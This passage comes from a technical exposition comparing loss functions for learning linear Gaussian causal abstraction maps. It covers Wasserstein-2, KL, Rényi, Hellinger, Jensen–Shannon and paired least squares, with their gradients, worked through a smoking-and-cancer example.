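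W2² = min over couplings of E|Y − Y′|².

The minimum over pairings is essential because it makes the distance from a distribution to itself zero. If we draw Y and Y′ independently from a distribution with variance σ², their mean squared distance is 2σ², but pairing each outcome with itself gives zero.

Let Y follow the mapped distribution, with mean m̂ and covariance Ŝ, and let Y′ follow the high-level distribution, with mean μ and covariance Σ. As before, δ = m̂ − μ. Expanding the square gives

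E|Y − Y′|² = |δ|² + tr Ŝ + tr Σ − 2 tr C,

where C holds the covariances between the coordinates of Y and those of Y′. Only C depends on the coupling, so the best coupling makes tr C as large as possible. In one dimension, with standard deviations s and σ, a covariance cannot exceed sσ, and the result is

W2² = δ² + (s − σ)².

In several dimensions, C can be any matrix for which Ŝ, Σ and C together form a valid covariance matrix for the pair. The largest possible trace, as *On the Bures-Wasserstein distance between positive definite matrices* (2017) explains, is that of a matrix square root, which gives

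W2² = |δ|² + tr[ Ŝ + Σ − 2(Σ^½ ŜΣ^½)^½ ].

The second part is the squared Bures distance between the two covariances, or the Bures term for short. W2 is symmetric, so unlike KL, it doesn't require choosing a direction.

### The matrix square root

The square root of a covariance matrix is the symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues whose square is the original. We compute it by keeping the eigenvectors and replacing each eigenvalue with its square root. For example, the matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5) has eigenvalues 9 and 1, and its square root has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2).

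The Bures term simplifies when Ŝ and Σ commute, meaning that ŜΣ = ΣŜ. The two matrices then share a set of eigenvectors, and the term becomes

tr[(Ŝ^½ − Σ^½)²],

the sum of the squared entries of the difference between the square roots (the squared Frobenius distance). Along each shared axis this is the one-dimensional (s − σ)². Felekis and colleagues use the simplification to compare noise distributions. Independent noise terms have diagonal covariances, and diagonal matrices always commute. The covariances of the variables themselves usually don't, and then the simplified expression is too large.

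The full formula can be computed without two explicit matrix square roots, because the trace of (Σ^½ ŜΣ^½)^½ is the sum of the square roots of the eigenvalues of ŜΣ. For two high-level variables, this sum equals √(tr(ŜΣ) + 2√det(ŜΣ)), which is simple enough to evaluate by hand. Yun and Zemel (2025), in *Gaussian Optimal Transport Beyond Brenier's Theorem*, point out that any matrix G with GGᵀ = Ŝ can replace the square root of Ŝ in such formulas. One choice is the triangular Cholesky factor, which is faster and more stable to compute than the square root.

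### The transport map

If Ŝ is invertible, the best coupling pairs each mapped outcome y with exactly one high-level outcome:

y ↦ μ + R(y − m̂),  R = Ŝ^−½ (Ŝ^½ ΣŜ^½)^½ Ŝ^−½.

This is the optimal transport map. R is symmetric and satisfies RŜR = Σ, so the mapped outcomes have covariance Σ. R stretches or shrinks them along perpendicular axes, without rotation.

Other matrices also produce the right covariance but move outcomes further than necessary. One is Σ^½Ŝ^−½, which equals R only if the covariances commute. Felekis and colleagues use this simpler matrix in one of their baselines, which averages the interventional distributions at each level and aligns the two averages. They call it the optimal transport map, but it is only optimal if the covariances commute.

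The transport map is different from the abstraction map T. There is one T for all interventions, whereas the transport map depends on the intervention and describes the correction that T leaves undone. In the running example, it sends N(tx, 2t²) to N(2x, 2) by

y ↦ y/t + x.

With t = 1, the correction is to add x to every outcome, which is the missing half of smoking's effect.

### The objective with the noise held fixed

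The method of Felekis and colleagues, called DiRoCA, looks for a map that stays accurate when the noise distributions change. If the noise distributions are fixed, the Gaussian version reduces to minimising

e(T) = Σᵢ qᵢ W2²( N(Tmᵢ, TSᵢTᵀ), N(μᵢ, Σᵢ) ),

the expected squared W2 between the mapped and high-level distributions. They use this simpler version as a baseline and minimise it by gradient descent. Written out, the error for each intervention is

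|Tmᵢ − μᵢ|² + tr(TSᵢTᵀ) + tr Σᵢ − 2 tr(Σᵢ^½ TSᵢTᵀ Σᵢ^½)^½.

The first two terms are quadratic in T, the third is constant, and the last makes the gradient more complicated. The last term also keeps the map from shrinking all variation to zero, because it lowers the distance when mapped variation can be paired with high-level variation.

The minimisation runs over every h×ℓ matrix, so in the running example it could return the blended map Y₂ = X₁ + X₃ unless we separately restrict T to constructive maps.

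*Networks of Causal Abstractions* (D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa, 2025) uses the same Gaussian formula for a different reason. Its models produce mixtures of Gaussians, and KL between mixtures has no closed form. The method matches the components of the low-level mixture with those of the high-level one and averages the squared W2 over the matched pairs. Each pair consists of two Gaussians, so every term has an exact formula. The method learns the matching together with the map, whose rows must be orthonormal. The average is an upper bound on the squared W2 between the mixtures, because pairing whole components is only one way to pair their outcomes.

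### The minimiser in the running example

Under do(X₁ = x), the mapped Y₂ is tx + t√2·Z and the high-level Y₂ is 2x + √2·Z, where Z is a standard Gaussian. For positive t, the best coupling uses the same Z in both. The difference between the paired outcomes is (t − 2)x + √2(t − 1)Z, and its mean square is

(t − 2)²x² + 2(t − 1)².

At x = 1 the loss is (t − 2)² + 2(t − 1)². Its derivative, 6t − 8, is zero at t = 4/3, where the loss is 0.667, compared with 1 at t = 1 and 2 at t = 2. For negative t the loss is above 6, its value at t = 0.

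The minimiser is larger than those of both KL directions, and this remains true for larger settings of smoking:

| Intervention | Best t, KL(mapped‖high) | Best t, KL(high‖mapped) | Best t, W2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| do(X₁ = 1) | 1.215 | 1.303 | 1.333 |
| do(X₁ = 2) | 1.549 | 1.606 | 1.667 |
| do(X₁ = 3) | 1.741 | 1.765 | 1.818 |

To see why, divide the squared W2 at x = 1 by the high-level variance, 2, and double KL(mapped‖high). Neither change affects a minimiser. The two losses become

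W2:  (t − 2)²/2 + (t − 1)²,

KL:  (t − 2)²/2 + t² − 1 − ln t².

W2 and KL now penalize errors in the mean identically and differ only in their penalties for errors in the noise. At t = 1.1, where the mapped standard deviation is 10 per cent too large, W2 adds 0.010 and KL adds 0.019. For small errors, KL weights the noise twice as heavily as W2 does, relative to the mean. Minimizing W2 therefore gives a better causal effect but more excess noise than minimizing KL.

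The factor of two comes from how W2² and the KL divergence weight small changes in mean and standard deviation. If the mean of a Gaussian with standard deviation s changes by a small amount dm and its standard deviation by ds, W2² between the original and the changed Gaussian is dm² + ds². Twice the KL divergence between them is approximately (dm² + 2ds²)/s². This second expression defines the Fisher–Rao distance, which *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) compares with W2. A Gaussian with zero variance is infinitely far from every other Gaussian under the Fisher–Rao distance but at a finite distance under W2.

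Dividing by s² has no effect on the running example, since the high-level variance of Y₂ is 2 under every intervention, but it matters when variances differ. An error of 0.1 in the mean of a high-level variable adds 0.01 to the squared W2 whatever the variable's standard deviation. W2 therefore gives most weight to variables with large errors in their units of measurement, rather than to the most predictable ones as KL does.

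Raising the mapped variance above the high-level variance can partly offset a mean error under KL(high‖mapped), but not under W2. If every available map has mean error δ but its variance is free, the W2 loss is lowest when the mapped variance equals the high-level variance, and the remaining loss is δ².

### Hard interventions need no repair

The W2 formula contains no inverse covariance and no determinant, so it applies unchanged when a covariance is singular. Cai and Lim make the general point that W2 stays finite for distributions that have no densities relative to each other. Under do(X₁ = 1), the covariances of (Y₁, Y₂) are diag(0, 2t²) and diag(0, 2). They commute, and the formula gives

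0 + (t − 2)² + 0 + 2(t − 1)²,

where the zeros are the contributions of Y₁.

Keeping Y₁ also makes the loss sensitive to errors in it. If the map sets Y₁ = 1.01X₁, the squared W2 increases by 0.0001. If it sets Y₁ = X₁ + εX₂, which mixes a little tar into the smoking variable, Y₁ has a mean error of ε and a standard deviation of ε, and the loss increases by 2ε². W2 grows smoothly where KL would be infinite, so a learner that starts with a wrong first row can use the gradient to correct it.

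The covariances diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1), for which the modified KL formula gave −1, have a squared W2 of 2 when the means are equal. The W2 formula also applies to some interventions in the smoking problem of Felekis and colleagues that fix both smoking and tar, leaving the noise in cancer as the only source of variation.

A transport map does not always exist, because a map cannot spread a single point into a whole distribution. If t = 0, for example, every mapped outcome under do(X₁ = 1) is the point (1, 0). A coupling can still pair that point with all the high-level outcomes, and the loss is 4 + 2 = 6. A map exists only in the other direction, sending every high-level outcome to the point.

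*Procrustes Metrics on Covariance Operators and Optimal Transportation of Gaussian Processes* (2018) gives a formula for the map when every direction without variation in the first Gaussian also has none in the second, and reports that this condition is also necessary. Yun and Zemel prove that a weaker condition is enough in finite dimensions, namely that the first covariance has at least as high a rank as the second. An optimal map therefore always exists from at least one of the Gaussians to the other. Their result covers the covariances diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1), which fail the older condition. In this case, sending (y, 0) to (0, y) and sending it to (0, −y) are both optimal, so the map need not be unique. The loss is unaffected because it depends only on the least mean squared distance, whether or not a map achieves it.

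Because W2 is finite and counts a violated condition as one more squared error, minimizing it can leave a small violation if that improves the fit elsewhere. This is a drawback if a user needs a condition such as "the smoking variable equals the value we set" to hold exactly. Such a condition belongs in the restrictions on T.

### Dependence on units

Any invertible change of the high-level coordinates leaves KL unchanged, but only changes that preserve distances leave W2 unchanged in general. Cai and Lim prove that a map with orthonormal rows never increases W2, whatever offset it adds. If the matrix is square, its inverse is also such a map, so W2 cannot decrease either. No other linear change of coordinates preserves W2 for every pair of distributions, because the W2 between two distributions that are single points is the distance between those points.

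The same fact affects abstractions built in two stages. Unlike KL, W2 satisfies the triangle inequality, so the total error is at most the sum of the two stages' errors when all are measured in the same space. But a second map that stretches some distances fivefold can make the first stage's W2 error five times as large, whereas no second map can increase a KL error.

Changing the units of all high-level variables by the same factor multiplies the loss by a constant and does not change the best map. The same is true for the running example under do(X₁ = x) if we change only the units of cancer, because both routes agree on smoking. Rescaling one variable can change the best map when reducing the error in that variable increases the error in another.

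Take again the two high-level variables with variance 1 and correlation 0.8, which no constructive map can reproduce from independent low-level blocks. Let each block be a single variable of variance 1, and let the map multiply the two by t₁ and t₂. Now record the second high-level variable in units c times smaller, in both distributions. With t₁ and t₂ positive and still expressed in the old units, the squared W2 is

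t₁² + c²t₂² + 1 + c² − 2√(t₁² + c⁴t₂² + 1.2c²t₁t₂).

In the original units (c = 1), the minimum is at t₁ = t₂ = 0.894, which gives both variables a variance of 0.80. With c = 2, the best variances are 0.48 and 0.98. With c = 10, they are 0.36 and 1.00, so changing one variable from centimetres to millimetres cuts the learned variance of the other by more than half.

This happens because errors in the second variable dominate the distance when its values are numerically large, so the best coupling pairs outcomes that agree on it almost exactly. Among high-level outcomes with the same value of the second variable, the first has variance 0.36. The mapped first variable is independent of the second, so it can match only this remaining variation. In equal units, both the coupling and the map trade off errors in the two variables.

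In the running example without an intervention, the choice of units also determines what the loss tests. The pair (Y₁, Y₂) now has covariance rows (1, t) and (t, 3t²) on the mapped side, and (1, 2) and (2, 6) on the high-level side. If the units make smoking dominate, the coupling pairs people who smoke equally, so the loss compares their cancer and tests the mechanism. The minimiser then approaches 4/3, the same as under do(X₁ = 1). If cancer dominates, the coupling pairs people by cancer alone, and the minimiser approaches √2 ≈ 1.414, which matches only cancer's total variance.

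In the original units the minimiser is 1.413, which is almost entirely the second case. The squared W2 there is only 0.098, but the same map has a loss of 0.686 under do(X₁ = 1). The hard intervention reveals the error because it gives everyone the same level of smoking, so the coupling cannot lower the loss of a wrong mechanism by pairing people who smoke different amounts. KL's mechanism term detects the error without an intervention.

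### Standardising and weighted distances

One response is to standardise each high-level variable by dividing it by its standard deviation before computing W2. For the correlated pair, this gives variances of 0.80 regardless of the original units.

The divisor has to come from the high-level model and apply to both distributions. If we divided each mapped variable by its own standard deviation, t would cancel from both the mean and the noise of cancer, and the loss could not determine the size of t. The divisor should also be the same for all interventions, because a hard intervention makes the standard deviation of the fixed variable zero. We could use, for instance, the standard deviation without any intervention.

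Standardising removes the dependence on units but not on other changes of coordinates, such as replacing two test scores with their sum and difference. A more general remedy changes the distance itself, replacing |y − y′|² with

(y − y′)ᵀW(y − y′)

for a chosen positive definite matrix W. This weighted ground metric gives the ordinary W2 between W^½Y and W^½Y′, so the Gaussian formula still applies. Standardising is the case where W is diagonal and holds the inverse variances. If W is the inverse of a full reference covariance, the result is the Mahalanobis distance. *Approximating Measures on Function Spaces* (2026) describes transport under this distance in three steps: transform the variables so that the reference covariance becomes the identity, transport them in the ordinary way, and undo the transformation.

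With this choice, W2 is invariant to every invertible linear change of coordinates, provided the reference covariance changes with the variables. If y becomes Ay, then W becomes A⁻ᵀWA⁻¹ and the A's cancel, as they do in KL. Only the reference covariance has to be invertible, so the covariances under individual interventions may still be singular. The high-level covariance without an intervention is usually a suitable reference.

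But making W2 invariant does not make it agree with KL, or with standardised W2. For the correlated pair, the five losses choose these variances:

| Loss | Variance of first variable | Variance of second variable |
|---|---|---|
| KL(high‖mapped) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| W2, equal units or standardised | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| W2, second variable in units ten times smaller | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| KL(mapped‖high) | 0.36 | 0.36 |
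| W2, Mahalanobis distance | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The Mahalanobis version gives the smallest variances because it weights errors heavily in directions where the high-level outcomes vary little. The difference between the two variables is such a direction, since their correlation keeps them close together. When the mapped variables are independent, their difference varies too much, and the map can reduce this excess only by shrinking both variables.

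W is therefore a modelling decision that can reflect what the abstraction is for. If the high-level variables are hospital costs and deaths, someone has to decide how many dollars of error are as bad as an error of one death. Raw W2 sets this trade-off through whatever units the data use, and the Mahalanobis version sets it through the variances and correlations of the reference distribution.

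## Other losses: Bhattacharyya, Rényi, Jensen–Shannon and paired least squares

Several other losses have exact Gaussian formulas in the same means and covariances as KL and W2. Existing methods also use the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the mean squared difference between paired samples. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the usual choice for models with finitely many states, but it has no exact formula for Gaussians. The mean squared difference can be lower for a wrong map than for an exact one.

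### Symmetrised KL and the Rényi family

The simplest way to avoid choosing a direction of KL is to add the two directions together. The log-determinants cancel, leaving

½[ tr(Σ⁻¹Ŝ) + tr(Ŝ⁻¹Σ) − 2h + δᵀ(Σ⁻¹ + Ŝ⁻¹)δ ].

In the running example under do(X₁ = 1), this symmetrised KL has its minimum at t ≈ 1.255, between the minimisers of the two directions (1.215 and 1.303).

The Rényi divergence of order α, for positive α other than 1, is

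D_α(p‖q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln ∫ p(y)^α q(y)^(1−α) dy.

It approaches KL(p‖q) as α approaches 1. For two Gaussians, the integrand is the exponential of a quadratic, and integrating it gives

D_α(mapped‖high) = (α/2) δᵀΣ_α⁻¹δ + 1/(2(1 − α)) · ln[ det Σ_α / ((det Ŝ)^(1−α) (det Σ)^α) ],

with Σ_α = αΣ + (1 − α)Ŝ.

When α is below 1, Σ_α is a weighted average of the two covariances, and the divergence is finite whenever both are invertible. When α is above 1, the weight on Ŝ is negative, and the divergence is finite only if Σ_α is positive definite. This requires every eigenvalue of Σ⁻¹Ŝ to be below α/(α − 1). For α = 2, the mapped variance must be less than twice the high-level variance in every direction.

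That condition has a drastic effect in the running example. The mapped variance is t² times the high-level variance, so the order-2 divergence is infinite from t = √2 upwards. The map with the correct causal effect, t = 2, has infinite error. Below √2, the loss under do(X₁ = x) is

(t − 2)²x²/(4 − 2t²) − ½ ln(t²(2 − t²)).

Among positive values of t, both terms are smallest at t = 1, so the best map is t = 1 for every nonzero x. Raising t above 1 brings the mean closer to its target, but it also shrinks Σ_α, which sets the unit for the mean error. The learner finds at most half the effect of smoking, however large the interventions are. Under KL and W2, the best t approaches 2 as x grows.

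Orders below 1 have a milder effect on the best map than orders above 1. D_α(p‖q) equals D_{1−α}(q‖p) multiplied by α/(1 − α), so as α approaches 0, the best map approaches the one that minimizes KL(high‖mapped). Under do(X₁ = 1), the best t is 1.303 for α near 0, 1.215 for α = 1, and 1 for α = 2.

### Bhattacharyya and Hellinger

At α = ½ the two directions agree. Half of the Rényi divergence of that order is the Bhattacharyya distance, which is minus the logarithm of the overlap ∫√(p(y)q(y)) dy. With S̄ = (Ŝ + Σ)/2, the Gaussian formula is

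D_B = ⅛ δᵀS̄⁻¹δ + ½ ln[ det S̄ / √(det Ŝ · det Σ) ].

The squared Hellinger distance is one minus the overlap:

H² = 1 − exp(−D_B).

For a single intervention, both have the same minimiser, because H² always increases with D_B. In the running example,

D_B = (t − 2)²x²/(8(t² + 1)) + ½ ln((t² + 1)/(2t)),

and at x = 1 the minimum is at t ≈ 1.275, where D_B and H² are both about 0.04.

| Loss | Best t, do(X₁ = 1) | Best t, do(X₁ = 3) |
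|---|---|---|
| Rényi of order 2, (mapped‖high) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| KL(mapped‖high) | 1.215 | 1.741 |
| Symmetrised KL | 1.255 | 1.748 |
| Bhattacharyya or Hellinger | 1.275 | 1.760 |
| KL(high‖mapped) | 1.303 | 1.765 |
| Rényi of order 2, (high‖mapped) | 1.327 | 1.769 |
| W2 | 1.333 | 1.818 |

Apart from the first row, the choice of loss matters less here than the choice of intervention.

Unlike the other losses, Hellinger has an upper limit, since H² never exceeds 1. One very bad intervention therefore cannot dominate an average, but the loss is nearly flat when the distributions are far apart. At t = 1, D_B is x²/16. For x = 4, H² is 0.63 and falls at a rate of 1.1 as t increases. For x = 10, H² is 0.998 and the rate is 0.04. For x = 20, the rate is about one billionth, while KL(mapped‖high) falls at a rate of 200. A learner with a poor initial map of a very predictable variable could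 easily start in this flat region.

All the losses in this family compare densities, so like KL they do not depend on the units of the high-level variables, and they have the same problem with hard interventions. If the map sets Y₁ = 1.01X₁, then under do(X₁ = 1) the Bhattacharyya distance is infinite and H² is 1. H² would also be 1 if the map set Y₁ = 100X₁, so it does not show which map is closer.

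*Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies image models that replace each feature vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. It uses the Gaussian W2 formula to train the codebook to match the distribution of the features, and reports comparable performance with maximum mean discrepancy, which does not assume Gaussians. Codebook entries can move freely, so a close match is usually possible, and losses that agree on what counts as a perfect match should then give similar results. This may not carry over to abstraction maps, which have far less freedom, because the losses disagree precisely when no exact map exists.

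### Errors along a chain of abstractions

Modellers often simplify a system in stages and check each new model only against the previous one. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, argue that abstraction error should be defined so that this practice is safe, with the error of the whole chain at most the sum of the errors of its stages.

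KL does not have this property. In one example, two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room. The first simplification removes the influence of one, and the second removes that of the other. When an intervention sets both to their highest setting, the KL errors of the two stages are 0.22 and 0.39, but the total error is 1.52. In the original model, the temperature has a 39 per cent chance of being above its lowest value, but in the final model this is very unlikely. Rischel and Weichwald also prove that the total error can be arbitrarily large even when the errors of both stages are arbitrarily small.

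Their proof uses distributions whose tails shrink at very different rates, such as 1/2ⁿ and 1/n³. Such an extreme case cannot occur with Gaussians, because the bound of Zhang and colleagues limits the total KL error once both stages have small errors. But the total can still exceed the sum of the stage errors. For three Gaussians with variance 1 and means 0, 1 and 2, each stage has a KL error of 0.5 and the total is 2, twice the sum. The same doubling occurs for symmetrised KL and for the Rényi and Bhattacharyya divergences, because with equal covariances they are all proportional to the squared difference in means.

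A distance d needs two properties for errors to add. Let A, B and C be the distributions of the detailed, intermediate and coarse models under matching interventions, and let T₁ and T₂ be the two maps. Then

d(T₂T₁A, C) ≤ d(T₂T₁A, T₂B) + d(T₂B, C) ≤ d(T₁A, B) + d(T₂B, C).

The first step uses the triangle inequality, which KL does not satisfy. The second requires that sending two distributions through the same map never moves them further apart. Rischel and Weichwald note that Wasserstein distances have this property only if the maps never stretch distances. They also object that any Wasserstein distance requires the modeller to decide how important each high-level variable is before knowing whether it is a good variable to have.

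They use the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has both properties, and take the largest error over interventions. In the air conditioner example, the two stages then have errors of 0.20 and 0.22, and the total error is 0.37.

In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for errors averaged over interventions. They use total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Averaging also requires the intervention weights at the different levels to be consistent. For instance, if the weights are set at the lowest level, the intervention map of the first stage must turn them into the weights that the second stage uses.

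Méloux and colleagues also give an approximate bound for KL. The total is at most the sum of the two errors plus a term proportional to the square root of the second stage's error. For small errors the square root is the largest part, since an error of 0.01 has a square root of 0.1. The bound also assumes that the logarithm of the ratio between two of the densities stays below a fixed size. For two different Gaussians, this logarithm is a linear or quadratic function of the outcome and grows without limit, so the bound does not cover inexact Gaussian abstractions. The bound from Zhang and colleagues does cover them and has no square-root term of this kind.

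### Why Jensen–Shannon has no Gaussian formula

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how easily we can tell which of two distributions an outcome came from. If a fair coin toss decides whether the outcome is drawn from the mapped distribution or the high-level one, the divergence is the information, in bits, that the outcome gives about the toss. It is 0 if the distributions are equal and 1 if they don't overlap. Rischel and Weichwald turn this into a game that could test a model against reality. A player sees an intervention and an outcome, and bets on whether the outcome came from the real system or from the model. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, the best player's expected score is the divergence.

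An equivalent definition uses the midpoint distribution M, whose density is the average of the two densities:

JS = ½ KL(mapped‖M) + ½ KL(high‖M).

M is a mixture of two Gaussians and is not itself Gaussian unless the two are equal. The KL formula for Gaussians is simple because the logarithm of a Gaussian density is quadratic, so its average depends only on means and covariances. The logarithm of M is the logarithm of a sum of two exponentials. Its average has no such formula, so a learner has to approximate it by sampling or numerical integration. For models with finitely many states, the average is a finite sum, so no approximation is needed.

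One workaround replaces M with the Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance. The result is

½ ln[ det(S̄ + δδᵀ/4) / √(det Ŝ · det Σ) ],

which exceeds the Jensen–Shannon divergence (in natural-logarithm units) by the KL divergence from M to that Gaussian. It is still zero only for exact maps, and its minimiser under do(X₁ = 1) is t ≈ 1.265. But it has no upper limit, and nothing guarantees that its errors add along a chain.

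The Hellinger distance H is a better substitute. It satisfies the triangle inequality because, up to a constant, it is the ordinary distance between the functions √p and √q. It also never increases when both distributions pass through the same map. These two properties are enough for the argument about chains, which does not require finite models. For the Gaussians with means 0, 1 and 2, H is 0.343 for each step and 0.627 from the first to the last, which is below the steps' sum of 0.686. The squared distance H² does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so the argument for a chain of abstractions must use H.

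Hellinger also stays close to Jensen–Shannon in value. Let θ be the probability, given an outcome, that the coin landed heads. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of 1 minus the entropy of θ in bits, and H² is the average of 1 − 2√(θ(1 − θ)). For every θ, the first quantity is between 1 and 1.44 times the second, so

H² ≤ JS ≤ 1.44 H².

At t = 1 and x = 1 in the running example, H² is 0.061 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.085. Both are at most 1, so Jensen–Shannon, like H², levels off when the distributions are far apart.

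### Paired least squares

Some methods compare samples directly, minimising the mean of |Tx − y|² over pairs (x, y) of low-level and high-level states under matching interventions. The loss is quadratic in T and requires no covariances or matrix square roots.

For any pairing, the expected loss is at least the squared W2. Pairing Tx, which follows the mapped distribution, with a sample from the high-level distribution gives a coupling of the two, and the squared W2 is the minimum expected loss over all couplings. Felekis and colleagues prove the finite-sample version, in which row i of one data matrix is paired with row i of the other.

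The gap between the loss and this minimum depends on the covariances between the paired outcomes. If the low-level and high-level samples are independent, these covariances are zero, and the loss is |δ|² + tr Ŝ + tr Σ, the squared mean error plus the two total variances. The term tr Σ is constant, but tr Ŝ grows with T, so the loss penalises large maps. This amounts to fitting the high-level means from the low-level means by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. The low-level noise sets the penalty.

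In the running example with independent pairs, the loss for Y₂ under do(X₁ = x) is

(t − 2)²x² + 2t² + 2,

which is smallest at t = 2x²/(x² + 2). At x = 1 this gives t = 2/3, far below the 4/3 that minimises W2. The map now understates both the effect of smoking and the noise. At x = 3 the minimiser is 1.64, and at x = 0 it is zero, which makes Y₂ a constant.

An exact map can also fail to minimise this loss. If V₂ has variance 8, t = 2 is exact, but the loss changes only in its constant, from 2 to 8. At x = 1 the minimiser is still 2/3, with a loss of 10.7, while the exact map has a loss of 16. More data does not help, because the expected loss itself has the wrong minimiser.

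With genuine pairs, by contrast, the minimiser depends on the correlation ρ between the low-level noise U₂ + U₃ and the high-level noise V₂ within each pair. In the original example at x = 1, it is (2 + 2ρ)/3, which rises from 2/3 when the noises are independent to 4/3 when they are perfectly correlated. Perfect correlation makes the pairing the optimal coupling, so the loss equals the squared W2.

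Genuine pairs, in which both members describe the same person, can even do better than W2 when there are no interventions. If both members of each pair also have the same smoking value, the paired loss is (t − 2)² + 2(t − 1)², the same as under do(X₁ = 1). The minimiser is again 4/3, rather than the 1.413 of W2, because genuine pairs cannot match people who smoke different amounts.

### Which pairs existing methods use

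Abs-LiNGAM, the learning method of Massidda and colleagues, uses genuine pairs, a small set of joint observations of both models, to speed up the discovery of a large low-level causal graph. It fits T to these pairs by least squares and sets very small coefficients to zero. In the simulations, each pair comes from a single draw of the low-level noise, which determines the low-level state directly and the high-level state through the exact relation between the two models' noise terms. Every pair therefore satisfies y = Tx exactly, and about as many pairs as there are low-level variables are enough to determine T. Consistent with this, the method recovers the low-level graph in the experiments about as well as ordinary causal discovery once the number of pairs approaches the number of low-level variables.

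The pairing is less clear in the sample-based version of DiRoCA. The method estimates the noise in each low-level and high-level observation by subtracting the causal equations' predictions. It reuses these noise values to generate data for every intervention, then compares row i of the low-level data with row i of the high-level data. In the main text, Felekis and colleagues call this "not an alignment assumption but a computational device" that avoids solving an optimal transport problem at every step. In the appendix, they give a stronger justification, that the two rows describe the same underlying unit and so the pairing is the causally correct one. But their framework treats the two models' noise distributions as independent, and their construction allows the two samples to have different sizes.

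Whether the pairing is harmless therefore depends on the data. Their battery manufacturing dataset takes its low-level and high-level measurements from two separate experimental settings, so matching rows cannot describe the same battery component. In their image experiment, an encoder computes the high-level state from the image, so genuine pairs are available.

If the rows at the two levels are unrelated, reusing the noise across interventions does not link them, so the penalty on tr Ŝ remains and the map shrinks. The paired loss is still an upper bound on the squared W2, as Felekis and colleagues prove, but it gives no lower bound on a map's error, and minimising it can lead away from an exact map. For unpaired linear Gaussian data, it is safer to estimate the means and covariances at each level separately and put them into the W2 formula, as the Gaussian version of DiRoCA does.

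## Gradients with respect to the map, and how they are descended

In the running example we could minimise each loss by solving an equation for t. When T has many unknown entries, a learner usually starts from a guess and improves it by gradient descent. At each step it computes the gradient, which is the matrix of slopes of the loss in each entry of T, and moves T a small distance in the opposite direction. Losses with similar minimisers can have very different gradients elsewhere, which affects which minimum descent reaches and how fast.

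### Deriving the gradients

T enters the losses only through the mapped mean m̂ = Tm and the mapped covariance Ŝ = TSTᵀ. A small change dT changes the mean by dT m and the covariance by dT STᵀ + TS dTᵀ. Suppose a loss changes by gᵀdm̂ + tr(A dŜ) when the mean and covariance change slightly, where g is a vector and A a symmetric matrix. Collecting the terms in dT gives

gradient = gmᵀ + 2ATS,

so for each loss we only have to find g and A.

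For KL(mapped‖high), the mean term gives g = Σ⁻¹δ. The trace term contributes ½Σ⁻¹ to A, and the log-determinant contributes −½Ŝ⁻¹, because the slope of ln det Ŝ is Ŝ⁻¹. The gradient is

(Σ⁻¹ − Ŝ⁻¹)TS + Σ⁻¹δmᵀ.

In KL(high‖mapped), Ŝ also appears inside an inverse, which changes by −Ŝ⁻¹ dŜ Ŝ⁻¹. The trace and mean terms together are tr(Ŝ⁻¹(Σ + δδᵀ)), and the gradient is

Ŝ⁻¹TS − Ŝ⁻¹(Σ + δδᵀ)Ŝ⁻¹TS + Ŝ⁻¹δmᵀ.

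The matrix Σ + δδᵀ is the inflated covariance that this direction of KL prefers when the map cannot remove a mean error.

D'Acunto and colleagues derive the gradient for zero means, writing V for Tᵀ and omitting the factor ½. In the present notation, their result is 2STᵀŜ⁻¹(I − ΣŜ⁻¹). Transposing and halving it gives Ŝ⁻¹TS − Ŝ⁻¹ΣŜ⁻¹TS, which matches the formula above with m and δ set to zero.

For the squared W2, the mean term gives g = 2δ. The trace of a matrix root M^½ changes by ½ tr(M^−½ dM), and applying this to M = Σ^½ŜΣ^½ gives

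A = I − Σ^½(Σ^½ŜΣ^½)^−½Σ^½.

The matrix after the minus sign is R, the matrix of the optimal transport map from the mapped distribution to the high-level one, in the form that Felekis and colleagues use. The gradient is therefore

2δmᵀ + 2(I − R)TS.

The second term vanishes when R = I, that is, when the mapped outcomes need no stretching.

*Gradient descent algorithms for Bures-Wasserstein barycenters* (2020) studies descent over Gaussians, where each step updates the mean and covariance separately. An abstraction learner cannot separate these updates, because the mean and covariance terms both depend on the same map T. At the W2 minimiser of the running example, t = 4/3, the mean term's slope of −4/3 cancels the covariance term's slope of +4/3.

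These formulas give a slope for every entry of T, including entries that a constructive map must keep at zero. At t = 1.215 under do(X₁ = 1), the gradient of KL(mapped‖high) for the cancer row is about (−0.39, −0.20, 0). The slope for X₃ is zero because t = 1.215 is the minimiser, but an unrestricted step would still add smoking and tar to the row and move towards a blended map. Multiplying the gradient entry by entry by a mask, with ones at the allowed entries and zeros elsewhere, prevents this.

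### How steep the losses are

In the running example under do(X₁ = 1), the slopes in t are

KL(mapped‖high):  3t/2 − 1 − 1/t,

KL(high‖mapped):  1/t + 1/t² − 3/t³,

W2²:  6t − 8 for positive t.

| t | KL(mapped‖high) | KL(high‖mapped) | W2² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −10.9 | −2890 | −7.4 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1 | −2 |
| 10 | 13.9 | 0.11 | 52 |

At t = 1, the slopes are similar in size. At t = 0.1, the mapped variance is only 0.02, and KL(high‖mapped) divides a large mean error by it. The slope of KL(mapped‖high) also goes to infinity as t approaches zero, but only as 1/t, because this growth comes from the log-determinant.

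For any number of variables, the W2 gradient stays bounded as the map T shrinks. Because RŜR = Σ, the sum of the squared entries of RTS is at most tr Σ times the largest eigenvalue of S. The other terms of the gradient grow no faster than T.

Suppose a learner runs gradient descent from t = 0.1 with a fixed step size of 0.01. With KL(mapped‖high) or W2, the first step moves t by about 0.1. With KL(high‖mapped), it moves t by 28.9, to 29. The slope there is 0.036, so the learner needs about 40,000 further steps to return to the minimiser at 1.303.

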